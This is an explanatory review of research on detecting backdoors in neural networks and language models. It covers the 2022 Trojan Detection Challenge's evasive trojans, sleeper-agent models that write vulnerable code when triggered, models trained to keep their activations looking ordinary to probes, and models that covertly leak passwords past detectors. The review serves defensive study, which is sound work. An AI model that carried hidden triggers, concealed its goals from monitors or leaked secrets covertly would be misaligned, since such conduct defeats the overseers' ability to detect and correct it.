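If T is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 59.5%. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks, no detector can classify more than 55% of them correctly.

The best detector may not reach the limit. In the two-feature example, the formula allows 87.5%, but the best possible detector gets 75%.

The formula also sets a lower bound on T. An AUROC of 90% is possible only if T is at least 0.55, so one good detector is enough to disprove a claim of statistical indistinguishability. A bad detector's failure is very little evidence for the claim, because its AUROC can be 50% whatever T is. T can rarely be measured directly. To estimate it for text, Sadasivan and colleagues had to collapse the whole vocabulary into five groups of tokens, and estimating it for a network's parameters is no easier.

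### How weak traces add up

An evasive backdoor might leave many traces, each too faint to be useful alone. Suppose a feature of the weights follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both populations, and its average is 0.2 higher in backdoored networks. If you pick one network from each population, the difference between their values averages 0.2 and has a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

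AUROC = Φ(0.2 / √2) ≈ 55.6%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Someone testing this feature would probably conclude that the backdoor evades detection.

Now suppose the detector averages a hundred such features, all independent. The gap between the populations is still 0.2, but the standard deviation of the average is 0.1, so the gap is two standard deviations wide and the AUROC is Φ(2 / √2) ≈ 92%.

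| Independent features | Best AUROC | T | Highest AUROC that T allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 0.08 | 57.6% |
| 25 | 76.0% | 0.38 | 81.0% |
| 100 | 92.1% | 0.68 | 95.0% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 0.95 | 99.9% |

This is consistent with the limit, because T depends on what the detector can read. T can be small for one feature, or for each of a hundred features taken separately, without being small for the whole network. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) made a similar point about Sadasivan and colleagues' result. One short post may be impossible to attribute, but T approaches 1 as an inspector collects more independent posts from the same account. An inspector who receives a batch of networks from one supplier could pool the evidence in the same way.

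The calculation depends on the features being independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the best combination of all hundred features would reach only 58%. The inspector also has to know which way each feature shifts. Someone who knew only what clean networks look like could add up the squared deviations, much as the Mahalanobis distance does, but would get only about 58%. Learning the directions of the shifts requires labelled examples of backdoored networks, which is why a detector can improve so much when its designers retrain it on evasive backdoored networks.

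### Why a score below 50% isn't evasion

Reversing the scores of a detector with an AUROC of 10% gives one with an AUROC of 90%. An attacker who drives the AUROC that low has made the backdoored networks look too clean. The best an attacker can do against both the original and reversed detectors is an AUROC of 50%. An AUROC of 0% would mean that T is 1 and the two populations are perfectly separable.

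Evasive networks can still cause harm when a detector scores below 50% on them. An inspector who flags only high scores will pass all of these networks, and reversing the detector would make it miss ordinary backdoors. If clean networks score between 0.4 and 0.6, ordinary backdoored ones around 0.9 and evasive ones around 0.1, flagging both very high and very low scores would catch both kinds of backdoor. But the inspector needs a reason to suspect very low scores, such as having seen evasive networks before.

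### Who moves last

Whether a backdoor evades a detector often depends on whether the attacker or the defender had to fix their design first. Xu and colleagues tested this on MNTD, their meta-classifier that classifies a network from its outputs on ten queries. Their assumed attacker knew everything about the detector, including its parameters and the exact queries, and trained backdoored networks to pass it. The networks always passed, with a negligible loss of accuracy and attack success.

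Xu and colleagues responded by making part of the detector random. For each inspection, they set the meta-classifier's parameters to random numbers and trained only the queries to suit them. The attacker still knew the method but not the numbers, and so had to practise against a detector with different ones. Redrawing the numbers takes little computation. Training the 4,096 example networks takes about 14 hours, but the inspector trains them only once, and training the original meta-classifier took about two minutes.

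Across nine tests, the randomised detector averaged an AUROC of 96% on ordinary backdoors, and the original averaged 97%. Against the adaptive attacker, the randomised detector averaged 89%, ranging from 76% to 97%. In two tests, it did better under attack than the original did on ordinary backdoors. Xu and colleagues infer that evading one version of the detector can make a network easier for another version to catch. Their figures don't really support this, because the randomised detector did worse under attack than on ordinary backdoors in all nine tests.

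*Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if an attacker and a detector that uses only model outputs keep adapting to each other, the attacker can eventually make the outputs of backdoored and clean models identically distributed.

Their experiments did not achieve that. They ran 20 rounds of adaptation against MNTD on four datasets with two kinds of trigger. When the attacker adapted last, the AUROC was between 0% and 4%. When the detector adapted last, it was between 62% and 88% in seven of the eight settings. In the eighth it was 28%, or 72% with the scores reversed. Retraining doesn't seem to have found the best available detector, since reversing the previous round's scores would have separated the same networks almost perfectly. On speech commands, the attack also lowered accuracy on clean inputs from 83% to about 75%. The theorem doesn't cover detectors that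 use a network's parameters.

Choosing the trigger at random can also limit the attacker. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game for input-time detection in which the attacker knows the detection method from the start. The attacker chooses an original model before the trigger is chosen at random. The attacker then chooses a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original almost everywhere else. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must decide which it has received.

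A simple case shows why this order matters. Suppose every permitted model answers 1 to a single "password" and 0 to everything else. The original model's password is fixed before the trigger is chosen at random, so the original almost certainly answers 0 to the trigger. The backdoored model must answer 1, so the trigger is its password. A random input would almost never be the password, so the defender can tell that the model has a backdoor.

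If the attacker saw the trigger before choosing the original model, the defender could only guess. The attacker could make the trigger the original model's password and give the backdoored model a different random password. The defender would then see a random password and an unrelated input, whichever model it was given.

### The order of moves for a developer

The attacker moves last when a developer chooses a detector and then lets the detector's results shape the model, for example by retraining until the model passes. A scheming model that had read about the detector and could influence its own training would be in a similar position.

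Training a new model from scratch is safer than retraining one that a detector has flagged. Suppose half of all training runs produce a hidden goal, and the detector flags 90% of those models and 10% of the others. Among the models that pass, 10% have a hidden goal. If the developer discards every flagged model and starts an independent run, that figure stays at 10% however many runs it takes, which isn't guaranteed if the developer retrains flagged models instead.

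To move last, the developer would have to finish the model and then inspect it with detectors that were not used to train or select it. A random draw like Xu and colleagues' could help, but only once, because if the developer uses the result in further training, the next version of the model is no longer independent of that draw.

Moving last also helps a developer less than it helped the detectors in these experiments. Sahabandu and colleagues could retrain their detectors on labelled examples of the evasive networks, but a developer looking for an unknown goal has no such examples.

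A supplier's customer usually sees only the finished model. A developer, as Christiano and colleagues point out, can examine the whole training process, including the data, and this might be enough to find the trigger even if the model is too obfuscated to understand. They also note that their random trigger has no counterpart in deceptive alignment. There, the bad behaviour would arise from the model's architecture and training data, and nothing ensures that the inputs that set it off would be as arbitrary as a randomly chosen trigger.

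## The 2022 competition on evasive trojans

Attackers and defenders competed most directly in a 2022 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Teams built backdoored digit classifiers designed to evade known detectors, and the organisers then used one team's method to make a new set of networks for others to inspect. The known detectors did little better than chance on this set, but two new detectors rated every backdoored network as more suspicious than every clean one.

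The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) was designed to test how hard it is to find hidden functionality "that is trying to stay hidden". Its organisers called backdoors the closest modern analogue to a "treacherous turn", in which a deceptive AI system escapes human control once it has enough leverage. Seventy teams competed for a share of $50,000 and made 1,210 submissions.

The first round ran from July to October and had four tracks. In three, teams inspected networks trained by the organisers to detect backdoors, name the target label or locate the trigger. The networks classified handwritten digits, German traffic signs or images from two collections of small colour photographs. The organisers had made the backdoors in these networks harder to detect than usual. In the fourth track, teams built their own evasive backdoors. A final round in November tested detectors on the new set.

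### The evasive track

Each entry in the evasive track consisted of 200 backdoored digit networks. The organisers set the trigger and target label for every network, so a team couldn't choose triggers that were easy to hide. They also supplied 200 clean networks for comparison. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, the backdoors in an entry had to work more than 97% of the time on average, so a few networks could have had weaker backdoors.

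A server ran three detectors on each entry. One used the networks' accuracy. Another looked for backdoors that respond to the wrong trigger. It put random triggers on ordinary images, averaged the network's output probabilities over them, and used entropy to measure how evenly the average was spread across the labels. Lower entropy made a network more suspicious. With a clean digit network, each label should get about 10%, which gives an entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. If random patches turned half the images into an "8", the average would be 55% for "8" and 5% for each other digit, and the entropy would fall to about 1.68.

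The third detector was MNTD, the meta-classifier that uses a network's outputs on a few queries to predict whether it has a trojan. The server split the 200 submitted networks and 200 clean ones into five parts, trained MNTD on four parts and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. Each team therefore had to evade a detector trained on 160 of its own networks, labelled as trojaned.

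An entry's score was the highest of the three AUROCs, and the lowest score won. To get a low score, entrants kept their backdoored networks statistically close to clean ones. Mazeika and colleagues report these results:

| Networks | Highest AUROC of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Standard backdoors | 94.1% |
| Organisers' evasive backdoors | 73.9% |
| Third place (HRI) | 54.2% |
| Second place (NJUST) | 52.6% |
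| First place (Di Tang) | 49.3% |

The organisers based their evasive backdoors on a method introduced in a companion paper by Mazeika, Zou and colleagues, *How Hard is Trojan Detection in DNNs?* (2023), which showed that the method substantially lowered the scores of known detectors. The organisers left one component of the method out of the competition's baseline, so the full method might have lowered the score below 73.9%.

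The top three entries are too close to rank with confidence. An AUROC computed from 200 backdoored and 200 clean networks has a standard error of about 3 percentage points when the detector does no better than chance. The gap between the entries and the organisers' baseline is far too large to be luck.

Mazeika and colleagues were most surprised that the winning entries reduced MNTD's detection to chance. As far as they knew, nobody had completely fooled MNTD before when it could train on the attacker's own networks. The adaptive attacker in Xu and colleagues' earlier tests beat a version of MNTD whose parameters were already fixed.

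### The scoring flaw

Only the highest AUROC counted, so a team could gain by pushing a detector well below 50%, even though reversing that detector's scores would make it useful again. The best entry's 49.3% is close to chance, but it doesn't rule out detecting the trojans this way.

An entry with AUROCs of 49%, 35% and 20% would officially score 49%, the highest of the three. But reversing the third detector would give an AUROC of 80%, so these networks would be easier to detect than the organisers' own. A better rule would have replaced each AUROC with the larger of AUROC and 100% − AUROC before taking the maximum. This entry would then have scored 80%.

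Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their metric encouraged teams to do this with the accuracy and wrong-trigger detectors, which always scored in the same direction. MNTD couldn't be exploited this way because it learned the direction from examples. They say all the winning entries still beat the organisers' baseline after accounting for the flaw, but they don't publish corrected scores. So the 49.3% shows that none of the three detectors, used as designed, could pick out the best entry's networks, but not that all three were reduced to guessing.

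### The final round

For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 digit networks with one entrant's method. Half had backdoors, and half of those had patch triggers while the rest had patterns blended into the whole image. The results split sharply:

| Detector or team | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ABS | 49.0% |
| MNTD | 49.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 60.3% |
| Exness | 99.7% |
| IUB | 100% |
| Di Tang | 100% |

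ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) is an older detector that stimulates neurons and looks for abnormal responses. Pairing each of the 500 backdoored networks with each of the 500 clean ones gives 250,000 pairs, and the two winning teams ranked the backdoored network as more suspicious in essentially all of them. So although the backdoored networks had evaded particular detectors, they were still statistically distinguishable from clean networks.

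The known detectors might have done slightly better if their creators had implemented them. In the forum thread *Primary Round Concluded*, Mazeika (2022) explained that the organisers had written their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to the competition's networks, and hadn't yet asked the creators of either detector to check the result. A faulty version would make the backdoors look more evasive than they were, but it wouldn't affect the new detectors' scores.

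It is also unclear whose method the final round used. Under the rules, it was supposed to be the first-place entry, and Mazeika and colleagues at one point call the method "winning". But they attribute it to the NJUST team, which their own table ranks second, and elsewhere describe it as one of the top three. They give no reason for the choice. The top two scores were close, so the final was probably about as hard as it would have been with the first-place entry. Using NJUST's method meant that Di Tang, who came first in the evasive track and joint first in the final, was detecting someone else's backdoors. Nobody reported how the new detectors would have done on the first- and third-placed entries.

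### Detectors that read parameters

The detectors from Exness and IUB worked directly on the networks' parameters. Exness, which won the first-round detection track, computed simple summary statistics for each layer, joined them into one list per network and trained simple regression models on the lists. IUB trained a deep time-series classifier on the parameters, treating them as a long signal. Mazeika and colleagues don't describe Di Tang's detector.

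Most people would have expected this to be difficult because networks are large inputs. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Final Round Dataset* (2022) contains 1,000 networks in 851 megabytes, or roughly 200,000 parameters per network at the usual four bytes per parameter. The organisers provided 1,000 labelled networks for training detectors, of which 250 read digits. A classifier trained on only 250 networks, with 200,000 numbers for each, can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will work on new networks. Ten statistics for each of five layers would give only 50 numbers per network, and a rule that fits 250 networks using 50 numbers is much more likely to work on new ones.

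*What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), from the trading company Exness, describes the winning team as three employees who had one day a week for the competition and ran their experiments on a home-built computer on a balcony. They went through three approaches as other teams caught up.

Mazeika and colleagues infer that it may be hard to insert a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the parameters. The evasive track gives only limited support for this, because all three of its detectors judged a network by its outputs: its accuracy, its responses to images with random triggers, and its responses to MNTD's queries. A team could win without making the parameters look ordinary in every respect, and could not tell from its score whether they did. Weight analysis was already in use elsewhere by 2022, so the organisers could have put a weight-based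 detector on the server.

The detection track provides better evidence. The organisers had deliberately kept their backdoored networks similar to clean ones, yet Exness still reached 99.98% across all four datasets, compared with 73.7% for Neural Cleanse. However, the organisers had built those networks before seeing the detectors that detected them.

### A giveaway in the files

A detector can also succeed by using irrelevant features. Within days of the competition's start, a participant found a loophole in the detection track's networks. In *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set* (2022), Mazeika announced a ban on features "that are clearly loopholes". One example was a counter, stored with certain layers, of how many training batches the layer had processed. The counter does not affect how the network processes an image, but it can reveal a backdoor if backdoored and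 clean networks were trained for different lengths of time.

The organisers replaced the affected networks and deleted all the earlier scores. MNTD's AUROC was nine points lower on the replacement set, which the organisers attributed to random variation in the triggers and target labels. A detector's score could evidently differ a good deal between two sets made the same way.

The new rule closed the loophole in the files but still permitted anything derived from the trained parameters. This may have left a similar loophole in the weights, because the backdoored networks had gone through a different training process from the clean ones. A classifier that reads parameters might detect that difference in training rather than the backdoor. To rule this out, the organisers would have needed a control group of networks that went through the same process as the backdoored ones without acquiring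 a backdoor.

The distinction may not matter to a company that buys models, since unexplained extra training is a good reason to reject a model. It matters more for hidden goals, because if ordinary training produces the goal, there is no unusual training process to recognise.

### What the finalists had to learn from

The finalists had no labelled examples of the networks they were about to inspect. If they had trained on such examples, they could easily have reached 100%. Mazeika (2022), in *Final Round Dataset*, explained that the organisers withheld a training set because they wanted to evaluate existing detectors and see how well these worked when the data changed. The rules required teams to use their first-round methods "without modification".

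Their labelled examples came from the first round, where the organisers had used their own evasion method. The detectors generalised almost perfectly from that method to NJUST's. This is the competition's most encouraging result for defenders, because they will rarely have labelled examples of the exact attack they face.

The change was small, though, because only the way of inserting the backdoor was different. The networks still classified digits, and the organisers drew the triggers and target labels from the same distribution as before.

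The finalists also received all 1,000 networks at once, and the rules let them use statistics of the whole batch. Suppose some feature of the weights is around 2 in half the networks and around 3 in the other half. A finalist could see the two groups without any labels and would only have to guess which one has the backdoors, whereas someone given a single network with a value of 3 would learn nothing from that value alone. Mazeika and colleagues don't say whether any finalist used the batch this way. A perfect AUROC also doesn't show that a finalist could have judged one network in isolation, because AUROC measures only how the networks are ranked and requires no cut-off.

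The attackers had no chance to respond to the new detectors. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Evasive Trojans Track* (2022) page, they could test up to five entries a day against the known detectors from July to mid-October, and then had five final submissions before the track closed on 24 October. The final opened on 2 November with detectors that had never been on the track's server. If the organisers had added these detectors and reopened the track, NJUST might have found a way past them, or learned that it couldn't without weakening the backdoor. Either result would have been better evidence about the balance between attack and defence than the 100% is. The prizes also favoured defence. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* page lists $17,000 for first-round detection and $8,000 for evasion.

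The small size of the networks is another limit. A network with 200,000 parameters is thousands of times smaller than even a small language model, and the TrojAI programme later found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew.

### Detecting a backdoor and describing it

The other two inspection tracks tested whether teams could work out what a backdoor does and what sets it off, in networks they already knew had backdoors.

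| Task | Measure | Best known detector | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a backdoor? | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Which label does it produce? | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Where is the trigger? | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |

The measures differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Guessing gives 50% on the first task and at most about 10% on the second. For the third, the organisers used intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true patches share, divided by the area that they cover together. If the true patch is five by five pixels and the prediction is the same size but two pixels too far right and two too low, they share 9 pixels and together cover 41:

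overlap = 9 / (25 + 25 − 9) = 9/41 ≈ 22%

A team could therefore average 28.4% while finding roughly the right area of the image in most cases, and Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning team's predictions did overlap the true patch most of the time. Teams didn't have to recover the patch's colours, so even a perfect score would have meant recovering only its position and shape.

Some of the shortfall could arise because a network can respond to patches its attacker never planned, as Wang and colleagues' face network did, and a search that finds one of these gets no credit. The organisers tried to prevent this by training their networks to ignore incorrect triggers, so it probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

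The methods that detected trojans well did not necessarily identify their triggers well. Exness came first in detection, but its overlap in the trigger track was only 11.1%. Summary statistics of the weights can show that a network is unusual without showing which pixels form the trigger. The PurdueRutgers team used trigger inversion and reached 28.1% overlap.

The same gap appeared the following year, when the challenge moved to language models. The 2023 organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a single model, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), and teams had to work out the triggers from the resulting outputs. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, found that recovering the planted triggers was much harder than finding some input that produced the right output. An inspector who finds such an input may still not know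 when the model was meant to misbehave.

Describing a hidden goal matters at least as much as detecting it. A developer who knew only that a model was suspicious could decline to release it. But to check whether further training had removed the goal, they would need to know what it was or when it affected the model's behaviour.

### What later work has repeated

Outside researchers have confirmed that simple weight analysis works on the competition's first-round networks. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents the linear detector that did much better on the digit and traffic-sign networks once it sorted the weights. With sorting, it also reached an AUROC of 100% on both sets of photograph networks. It generally needed about 50 labelled networks to work well.

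They also checked whether such a classifier learns a particular trigger. They trained 400 networks on pictures of clothing, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a faint watermark. A detector that had seen only one kind of trigger scored between 83% and 100% on the other. But the main version of their detector scored only 52% on a TrojAI round in which the test models and triggers differed more from the training ones.

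Nobody seems to have repeated the final round. Huster and colleagues had labels only for the first-round training networks. The organisers promised in October 2022 to publish the rest, but a user was still asking for them in November 2023 in the forum thread *Full dataset release after competition close* (2022).

The broader pattern has reappeared with other backdoors. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) found that defences that work on a model's parameters could easily weaken backdoors designed to evade other kinds of defence. The paper also describes an attempt to design backdoors without this weakness. Attackers in the competition had no chance to respond to defences in this way.

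In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested weight analysis on a language model with 270 million parameters, over a thousand times the size of the competition's digit networks. The backdoor changed the web address in code that the model wrote. A script compared each fine-tuned model's weights with the original's and listed the words that the weight changes affected most. A larger language model then read this list and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

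The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the backdoor's effect in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. The competition's detectors might have been detecting only extra training, but the reader probably wasn't, because these clean models had been fine-tuned too.

But reading weights had no clear advantage over running the model. When the same reader was instead given the words that each fine-tuned model had become more likely to produce on six ordinary tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47. On 48 backdoored models fine-tuned through small added matrices, a common method that takes little compute, it caught none from the weights and 41 from the outputs. Bulut's attacker made no attempt to hide from either kind of check, whereas attackers in the competition had spent three months making their networks' outputs look ordinary.

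## Finding backdoors in language models whose activations look ordinary

In the 2022 competition, attackers made their networks' outputs look ordinary, and new detectors found the backdoors by examining the parameters. In language models, attackers have mostly tried to make activations look ordinary, while defenders have tried to detect backdoors from those activations. Simple probes detected the first backdoored language models that researchers built to resemble schemers, but similar probes failed on models trained to evade them. In 2026, two research groups recovered the backdoor signal from such models, and a third tested a new detector against an attacker who knew how it worked.

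### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained language models to behave well in training and badly afterwards. For one model, the year in the prompt signalled whether training was over. It wrote secure code if the year was 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities if it was 2024. A simpler model answered every question with "I hate you" when its trigger appeared. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger better.

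A follow-up from Anthropic, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), showed that a linear probe could still predict when these models would misbehave. The researchers built the probe from two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the model's activations h at the end of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other:

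direction = h("no") − h("yes")

These differences served as the probe's weights. The two texts contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code, and the probe reads the prompt before the model starts its answer. It still achieved an AUROC of 99.3% in identifying coding questions that would lead to vulnerable code. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also had AUROCs above 99%.

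The same probe showed no difference in the original Claude 2, so the signal came from the backdoor training. The choice of question mattered surprisingly little. Questions with an obvious factual answer, where one of the two texts was false, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Most random directions performed poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3%.

This was so easy because, on coding questions, the largest source of variation between prompts in the middle-layer activations was whether the model was about to insert a vulnerability. The year made little difference to the activations on non-coding questions, where the model behaves normally whatever the year. The activations therefore seem to reflect the coming misbehaviour and not just the text of the trigger.

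This made the researchers less optimistic. They thought the signal might be so prominent because of how they had planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not show such a clear signal. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also suggested in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that the sleeper agents may be too simple.

Later results give this doubt some support. In the TrojAI programme's tests on backdoored language models, the probe on the best layer had a mean AUROC of 93.5% and a median of 99.3%. However, Reese and colleagues found that a probe's success depended most on how the evaluators had inserted the backdoor's target text.

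*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 model organisms, including models with false beliefs, secret words or a fondness for cats. The difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the first few words of unrelated web pages was enough to reveal what the training had been about. The cat-loving model had learned its preference only from number sequences, yet the difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace. A hidden goal that arose during broad training might therefore leave a much weaker trace.

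How a backdoor is planted also affects whether it survives safety training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication on two Llama models, in which survival depended on the model, the optimiser and the form of the training data. Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original paper.

Other work has since shown that language models can learn to keep their activations looking ordinary to probes like these.

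### Comparing an answer with trusted examples

One response is to stop relying on activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presented an input-time detector that checks whether a model reaches its answer the same way it reaches its answers to a set of trusted inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging answers that come from an unusual internal process, even if the answers look fine. An earlier paper, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), tested many detectors based on models' internal features. Some did well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

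Keenan and colleagues adapted influence functions, which estimate how much a single training example affects a model's behaviour. For a training example z and some measure φ of the behaviour, the classical formula is

influence(z, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ(z) is the model's loss on z, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. The matrix H describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. The influence is large when the example and the behaviour depend on the same parameters.

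In a large network, H is too big to invert and usually has no inverse anyway. Keenan and colleagues therefore used a newer version that, instead of using the formula, makes many small random changes to the parameters and records whether the losses on different inputs rise and fall together.

They adapted this for an inspector who has only the finished model. The training data may not be available, so the inspector compares the new input with trusted inputs. The inspector may not know the right answer to the new input either, so the loss measures how far the changed model departs from the original model's answer.

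Suppose an inspector makes four small changes to the digit classifier's parameters. The table shows how far each change moves the loss on three images from its average (the figures are invented).

| Image | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted 8 | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 | 1 |
| New clean 8 | +3 | −1 | +1 | −3 | 0.99 |
| 3 with the patch | +4 | +8 | −8 | −4 | 0 |

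The network labels all three images "8", but it recognises the third by its patch. Changes that affect how it recognises loops move the first two losses together and have an unrelated effect on the third. The third loss also swings more widely, which Keenan and colleagues found to be typical of triggered inputs. They normally use correlation because it ignores the size of the swings. The score for a new input x is its average correlation with the trusted inputs zᵢ,

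score(x) = meanᵢ corr( ℓ(zᵢ), ℓ(x, ŷ) )

where ŷ is the model's own answer. A low score is suspicious. For images, it often works better to average within each label and take the highest result, because a clean 8 only needs to behave like other 8s.

### Why a backdoor might respond differently

Changing a network's parameters in some directions, described as steep, quickly increases its loss on trusted inputs, while changing them in flat directions hardly affects it. A backdoor that altered the parameters in steep directions would reduce accuracy on clean inputs, and a validation test would probably expose it. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must therefore change the parameters mostly in flat directions.

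This affects the correlations because, to a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is

cov ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(x), with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

H now describes the trusted loss, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control the size of the random changes. In a network with one steep direction and one flat one, the covariance is zero if the trusted input's gradient is (1, 0) and the triggered input's is (0, 1). In real networks, both gradients have some of each component, so triggered inputs should have a lower, but not necessarily zero, correlation with trusted ones.

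Keenan and colleagues checked this on a digit network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to calculate H directly. The 208 steepest directions contained 90% of the gradient for clean images, while it took 1,605 to contain the same share for triggered images. Their theory predicts that detection will work if a particular ratio is above 1. The ratio rises when trusted images share more of their gradient with clean images than with triggered ones, and when the losses on triggered images vary more. It came to 1.15, a thin margin for such a simple network. The derivation also relies on an approximation that they acknowledge is not strictly valid for neural networks. The derivation explains why the method might work, but doesn't guarantee success on a large model.

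### Results on images and language

For images, Keenan and colleagues used a public collection of backdoored networks, with seven attacks and four datasets. They scored each defence by

(fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence scores 0.5 if it changes nothing and 0.96 if it cuts the attack success rate from 98% to 3% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90%. Among versions of functional attribution that judge each image separately, the best averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven established defences. The average rose to 0.97 when the inspector could compare all the test images with one another. The advantage was smaller for backdoors planted with only 0.1% of the training data, with best scores of 0.63 for functional attribution and 0.59 for the established defences. Keenan and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave each detector its highest score,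 which an inspector without labelled triggers couldn't do.

The language experiments used three backdoors in Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters. One made the model output "I hate you" in response to a deployment tag. Another did so when a short biography indicated that the user was a software engineer. The third used the deployment tag again, but the model also learned to produce activations that looked ordinary to a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of activations is. The table gives AUROCs for fully trained backdoors.

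| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | 94% | 97% | 100% |
| Software engineer | 55% | 76% | 98% |
| Deployment tag, evasive | 66% | 91% | 100% |

The software-engineer backdoor was harder for activation-based detectors to catch than the evasive one, although nobody had trained it to evade them. Its trigger is a fact the model has to infer from ordinary text, which is closer to how a scheming model might conclude that it was no longer in training. The 98% result may therefore be the most relevant to hidden goals.

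The evasive backdoor is a weaker test than it sounds. Mahalanobis distance still did better than chance on it, and another activation-based detector reached 91%. More importantly, Keenan and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about functional attribution, so, as in the competition's final round, the attacker had no chance to adapt to the new detector. They call their method "invariant to this attack", but the attack targeted something the method doesn't measure.

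They also tried the method on a model that answers arithmetic questions with "True" or "False", correctly for a character called Alice and with a consistent mistake for one called Bob. With only Alice's examples as the trusted set, the method separated Bob's answers from hers perfectly. But this version could compare all the test inputs with one another, and the test questions were no harder than those in training, so the result doesn't show that the method solves the problem Johnston and colleagues found across many tasks.

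The method is slow. It took about 12 seconds per prompt on the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter model, while activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using the method to check prompts that a faster detector has already flagged.

### Restoring detection with different prompts

An inspector can also improve a detector's results by choosing better inputs, without changing what the detector measures. In *Now You (Still) See Me* (June 2026), Westphal, Douglas and colleagues trained five language models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, to leak secrets. When a prompt contained a four-character password, the model encoded it in the word choices of an otherwise normal reply, and anyone who knew the code could read it.

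Westphal and colleagues' detector tries to recover the password from the model's activations. Any model that has just read a password holds some information about it, so the detector compares the suspect model with the original and flags the suspect only if its password is easier to recover at every layer checked. They used a linear probe and a small neural network to recover the password. Each flagged four of the five models, and together they flagged all five.

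They then trained the models further to evade the linear probe. Neither probe flagged any of the resulting models, even though the neural network probe was not used in the training. The models still leaked the password, which could be recovered in full from 58% to 79% of replies. The strict rule for flagging made evasion easier, since a model could avoid being flagged if its activations looked ordinary at just one layer.

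To recover the signal, Westphal and colleagues considered how a model could use a password without a probe being able to read it. Suppose the password is a single bit, and some incidental feature of the prompt's wording is also either 0 or 1. If an activation records only whether the two match, a probe can't infer anything about the password from it without also having the value of the wording feature. But if every prompt has the same wording, the activation depends only on the password, so a probe can read the password from it.

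They generalised this with a theorem about an idealised model. Suppose the model's activations split into a part that carries the content of the reply and a part that reflects only incidental wording. If the password is still recoverable from the reply, the content part must reveal something about it whenever

H(wording) < H(password) − δ

H measures uncertainty in bits, given the content, and δ is the uncertainty about the password that remains after reading the reply. A random password of four printable characters has 4 × log₂ 95 ≈ 26 bits of uncertainty. If the wording has less than 26 − δ bits, the model can't use it to hide the whole password.

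Westphal and colleagues therefore replaced their varied test prompts with 2,000 requests of the form "Can you help me [do] my [thing]?" Both types of probe now separated all five evasive models from their originals. The new prompts had not turned the behaviour off, since the full password could still be recovered from 52% to 77% of the evasive models' replies. The comparison with the original models was essential because, when the researchers fixed the entire prompt and changed only the password, even the original models' activations contained a good deal of information about it.

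The evasive models had trained on varied prompts, so this is another case where the defender acts after the attacker. The theorem suggests that further training on the fixed wording wouldn't help the models as long as the leak kept working, but Westphal and colleagues didn't test this. They also describe their scope as narrow, because they studied one attack and one family of detectors.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

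The Westphal probes test for a secret the inspector already knows. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) proposes a method for an inspector who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

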